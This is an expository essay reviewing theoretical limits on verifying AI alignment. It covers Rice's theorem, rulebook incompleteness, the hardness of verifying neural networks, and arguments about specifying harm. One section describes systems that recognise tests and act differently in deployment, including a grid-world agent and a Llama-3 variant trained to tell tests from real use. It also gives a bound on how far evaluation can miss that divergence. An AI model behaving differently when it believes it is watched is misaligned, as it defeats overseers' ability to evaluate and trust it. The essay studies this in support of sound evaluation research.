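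Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply Rice's theorem to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. Their specification is a "judge", a program that accepts or rejects each of an AI system's outputs. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a system gives an accepted output for every input. To find out whether some program M ever stops, we could write a new system that first runs M and then, whatever the input, gives an output the judge accepts. If M stops, the new system meets the specification. If M runs forever, the new system fails because it never gives an output. The checker would therefore tell us whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

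Even a short program can be hard to judge. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI assistant and must block any that would open a safe. One program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians had not settled when Pérez-Acle wrote. A similar program could open the safe if it finds a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody could certify that program while the hypothesis was open, but its safety now follows from the Lean proof that Alpöge published in November 2026. This is consistent with Rice's theorem, which rules out a general procedure for judging all programs but not proofs about particular ones.

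Pérez-Acle compares three rules and asks what finite, checkable evidence can establish about programs that may run forever:

| Rule | Can evidence expose every violation? | Can evidence clear every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes, with a record of the run up to that moment | No, a later step might open it |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secret memos the program receives | No, a missing line may only be late | No, the reports might differ later |
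| Answer every customer eventually | No, a waiting customer may still get an answer | No, there is always another customer |

Any rulebook that never clears an unsafe program also fails to clear some safe program, however many rules we add. For any such rulebook, we can write a program q that searches for evidence, by the rulebook's standards, that q itself is safe, and opens the safe if it finds any. Such evidence can't exist, because q would then open the safe and the rulebook would have cleared an unsafe program. So q searches forever and never opens the safe, which makes it a safe program that the rulebook cannot clear. It is barely longer than the rulebook, since it contains only the rulebook and a few instructions. Adding q to the list of cleared programs produces a new rulebook, and we can write another safe program that the new rulebook cannot clear in the same way.

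A person who trusts the rulebook can follow this argument and conclude that q is safe, although the rulebook cannot confirm it. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves a related result, that an AI system that is accurate and trusted at spotting harmful programs cannot match human reasoning at that task. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) proves that no fixed sound verifier can certify every compliant system if systems can be arbitrarily complex, and recommends that each system come with its own proof.

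### Ways round the theorem

Melo and colleagues gave the standard reply to such results before most of the recent ones appeared. Nobody has to certify an arbitrary system, because developers can build one from parts that they have already proved correct. They can also add a filter. Whenever the judge rejects an output, the filter replaces it with a stock output that the judge accepts. The combined system always meets the specification, provided that the original system and the judge always finish and that every input has an acceptable output. (The faulty remainder specification in CLEVER breaks the last condition, because nothing is acceptable when p = 0.)

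A filter that often returns the stock output may leave the system useless. An agent that runs in a loop also needs a step limit, or it may never produce an output for the judge to check. Melo and colleagues concede that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

Time limits make every rule checkable, since the gatekeeper can run each program for the permitted number of steps. But Pérez-Acle proves that an always-correct checker must take nearly the full time limit on some programs. Checking every input is also slow, because a system with a 100-bit input has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10³⁰.

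Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper can avoid the problem by refusing some safe programs. It then needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. Simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggested that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". That finding is less reassuring if the assistant is trying to get a program past the gatekeeper, but a gatekeeper that refuses everything without a proof would also refuse q.

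### Neural networks

Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to today's language models because, as Agarwal notes, a model with a fixed context window and finite precision cannot carry out every possible computation. The obstacle to certifying such a model is the time it would take.

Many networks consist of units that add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. If we know which units output 0, the rest of the network is a linear formula and easy to check. But with 300 units, there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible combinations of which units output 0. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties of these networks is *NP-complete*. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

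The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose x, y and z are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and the puzzle includes the condition "x or y or not z". A unit that outputs max(0, z − x − y) gives 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. If the network has a similar unit for each condition and adds their outputs, the total is 0 exactly when all the conditions hold. (A few more units can check that each input is 0 or 1.) Deciding whether the network can output 0 therefore means deciding whether the puzzle has a solution, and nobody knows a fast method that does this for all such puzzles.

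Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the original proofs and showed that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) summarises further results. Checking networks that use rounded numbers, as real ones do, is probably harder still. Calculating the possible outputs only to within a tolerance is also NP-complete, so accepting a small error doesn't necessarily make the work easy.

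NP-completeness is a statement about the hardest cases. School timetabling is also NP-hard in general, yet schools produce timetables. Exact solvers can verify properties of moderate-sized networks, such as those that control machines, and a developer who wants a certificate can choose a network that a solver can handle. Nobody has verified a large language model this way, and the theorems don't show whether an equally capable system could be built that is easier to check.

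### The trilemma

In March 2026 Agarwal combined these results into a trilemma. No procedure for certifying alignment can be *sound* (it never certifies a misaligned system), *general* and *fast* (its running time grows only moderately with the size of the system). Any two are possible:

| Property given up | Example | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Exact solvers for networks | Correct answers that may take exponentially long |
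| Generality | Fast calculation of limits on a network's outputs | A guarantee for a restricted set of inputs |
| Soundness | Benchmarks and reward scores | A quick verdict on any system, which may be wrong |

The first row doesn't hold for every kind of system. If a system can carry out any computation, Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that is always right, however long it runs.

The March version had a worse problem, because no single notion of alignment fits two of its steps. One step used Rice's theorem and the hardness of checking networks, which apply only if alignment depends only on the function a system computes. Another step assumed that two networks computing the same function can differ in alignment. The units in a hidden layer of 512 can be put in about 10¹¹⁶⁶ different orders without changing the network's outputs, and Agarwal assumed that reordering them could change how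 well aligned the network is. If "alignment" means something different in each step, the steps don't combine into one theorem about one kind of certificate. It would also be odd for reordering units to change a system's aims, because it only relabels the parts.

Agarwal's May 2026 revision, *No Certificate for Alignment*, drops the second step and keeps two barriers: the difficulty of the computation and the assumption, described earlier, that no finite set of inputs settles whether a system is aligned. Making that assumption is very close to assuming the conclusion.

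The second barrier also assumes that the verifier can only ask the system questions. Agarwal illustrates it with a system that receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Asking about 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 cannot distinguish θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06. Asking about 0.05 can, and it gives the right verdict unless θ is exactly 0.05. Agarwal's general limit for this example depends on choosing the boundary of alignment after the verifier has fixed its questions. But a verifier who has the specification already knows the boundary, and doesn't need to ask questions at all if θ can be read in the code.

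Agarwal also reports an experiment on a trained network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, whose output should be at least 0.5 throughout a square region. A fast method certified up to 49% of the region and was inconclusive for 64% and above. This result shows the weakness of that method more than it supports the theorem. The 32 units divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each, so an exact check would be quick. The network was also right on only 95% of a grid of points, so it may not have met the specification.

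Two older results still hold. First, if a widely held conjecture is true, no fast procedure can classify every network correctly. Second, answers on finitely many inputs prove nothing about other inputs without assumptions that connect them.

Neither result rules out a sound, fast procedure whose certificates cover every input. A proof checker is such a procedure, but it certifies only systems for which somebody has found a proof. The revised paper obscures this option by defining "completeness" to mean both that the procedure rejects no aligned system and that its certificates cover every input. A developer with one system to certify needs only the second of these properties.

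### Systems that recognise a test

Tests of behaviour run into a further difficulty if the system can tell when it is under test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls the result *normative indistinguishability*, in which different underlying aims produce the same behaviour in every test. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees only behaviour, in finitely many situations.
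- The system can respond to signs of a test.
- Two possible aims lead to the same behaviour in all the tests and different behaviour elsewhere.

The tests therefore cannot show which aim the system has. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption, and it would hold even for a system that knew nothing about tests. The second assumption explains how the third could be true of a real system even after very long testing. Santos-Grueiro says that the theorem is "not intended as a universal impossibility result".

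In a simulation, an agent had to cross a grid without falling into lava. Every test layout had blue guardrails, but only half of the deployment layouts did. One agent always steered away from the lava. The other did so only when it saw many guardrails, and otherwise took a risky shortcut. In 100,000 runs of each kind, they failed almost equally often in tests (0.009% and 0.008%), but in deployment the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. A tester who removed the guardrails from a few layouts would have noticed the difference at once.

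Santos-Grueiro's version of Llama-3 learned to give one label when its instructions indicated a test and another when they indicated real use. It did this perfectly with the wording from its training. When the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning, it gave the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and no valid label in two-thirds. Tests with varied wording would therefore have revealed a problem, but a more capable system might recognise a test however its instructions were worded.

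Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behaviour can change between tests and use:

V ≤ √(2I)

Here V is the largest possible change in the probability of any behaviour, and I is the information (in natural units) that the system's observations carry about which setting it is in. If those observations let the system guess the setting correctly 55% of the time, I is about 0.005 and V is at most 0.1. A failure rate of 1% in tests could then be as high as 11% in use. To keep the change below a tenth of a percentage point, the evaluator would have to ensure that the system could guess correctly no more than 50.05% of the time. The system's observations include the tasks themselves, so the tests would have to look almost exactly like real use, and the evaluator would need to know that no other clue would let the system guess better.

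The theorem does not cover evidence from inside the system, such as the reward formula in the household robot's code, because the theorem's first assumption limits the evaluator to observing behaviour. For neural networks, Santos-Grueiro points to research on internal representations, but notes that nobody has established which internal features correspond to robust alignment and which to a shortcut that works only in tests.

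### Can a specification capture harm?

All the arguments so far would apply even if the specification were perfect. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that it can't be. Let O be the correct classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and let S be the specification. The *entropy* H(O) measures how uncertain O is before anyone reads the specification, with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The *mutual information* I(O; S) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is

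I(O; S) < H(O)

so some uncertainty about harm always remains.

The proof sketch assumes its conclusion in its first step, which is that O is external to the specification and therefore contains information that the specification lacks. The second step is that a perfect specification would lack nothing, which contradicts the first. But something can be external to a specification, in the ordinary sense, without containing information that the specification lacks. If someone tosses a coin and writes down the result, the coin is external to the notebook, yet the note removes all uncertainty about the result. What a user means by "sorted" also exists independently of any formula, and the two-part specification of sorting still captures it.

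Young's later paper, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, adds the condition that H(O) is above zero. It derives the inequality from externality and the *data processing inequality*, a standard theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. The theorem implies that a specification learned from examples contains no more information about harm than the examples do. But it establishes only "at most", where Young needs "less than", and the coin example shows that the two sides can be equal.

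Young proposes testing the claim by measuring how much people disagree. If about a quarter of people call each of a thousand medical decisions harmful, the entropy is about 0.8 bits, and a system whose predictions capture 0.4 bits falls short by 0.4 bits. This measurement can show that one system is imperfect, but not that every system must be. Disagreement also doesn't always mean that information is missing, because if there is no fact about who is right, a specification that records the split omits nothing.

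Young's examples are more persuasive than the inequality. If a hospital can treat either five moderately injured patients or one severely injured patient, the word "harm" doesn't determine which choice minimises it. This is a case of definitional uncertainty. The argument works for harm but not for sorting, so it has to be made separately for each concept. Young acknowledges that critics could challenge the assumptions about external reference. The later paper recommends adding physical limits that don't depend on the software, such as capping a robot's force so that its arm is too weak to break a vase, whatever value the robot gives b.

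Two other results concern how much information or communication a good specification requires. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) derives a minimum amount of information that a reward function must carry about the intended one to be safe. The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing how bad one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. Under that assumption, a specification has to be something like a long list. The household robot's owner has much more regular values, since "one vase is worth three rooms" determines the value of every combination. Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* proves that when many people and AI systems have to reach approximate agreement, or have many objectives to agree on, they need a minimum amount of communication no matter how much computing power they have. Both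 results give minimum requirements under stated conditions, and neither rules out an exact specification for a narrow task.

### "Neither solvable nor sufficient"

Großmann (2026) combines the two kinds of argument in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*. Großmann argues that the target is unclear because human values conflict and change, partly under the influence of AI systems. Even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee in general that a system will meet it, and systems that each meet their targets can still cause harm together.

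For the second claim, Großmann relies on Agarwal's revised paper, the complexity results for networks and *The Alignment Trap* (2025), which calls its five lines of proof "an airtight case". Großmann is more careful and concedes that these are worst-case results that leave restricted systems open, but argues that worst cases are the right standard for general guarantees. They are the right standard for a guarantee that one system will behave well on every input. Most of the cited theorems rule out giving such a guarantee for every system, but certifying one system doesn't require that.

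Großmann also cites Sarah Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Melo and colleagues' filter checks outputs rather than requests, but Ball and colleagues also found settings in which filtering outputs takes too much computation. A filter therefore works only if its judge is both correct and practical to run.

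Großmann, like earlier critics, replies to supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI that their guarantees depend on the specification and the world model. Großmann also argues against settling for approximate alignment, because rare failures add up over many uses.

Großmann also warns that if people decide what they intended only after seeing the result, they can call almost any harm "unintended", and misalignment becomes impossible to test. Großmann therefore wants the target fixed in advance.
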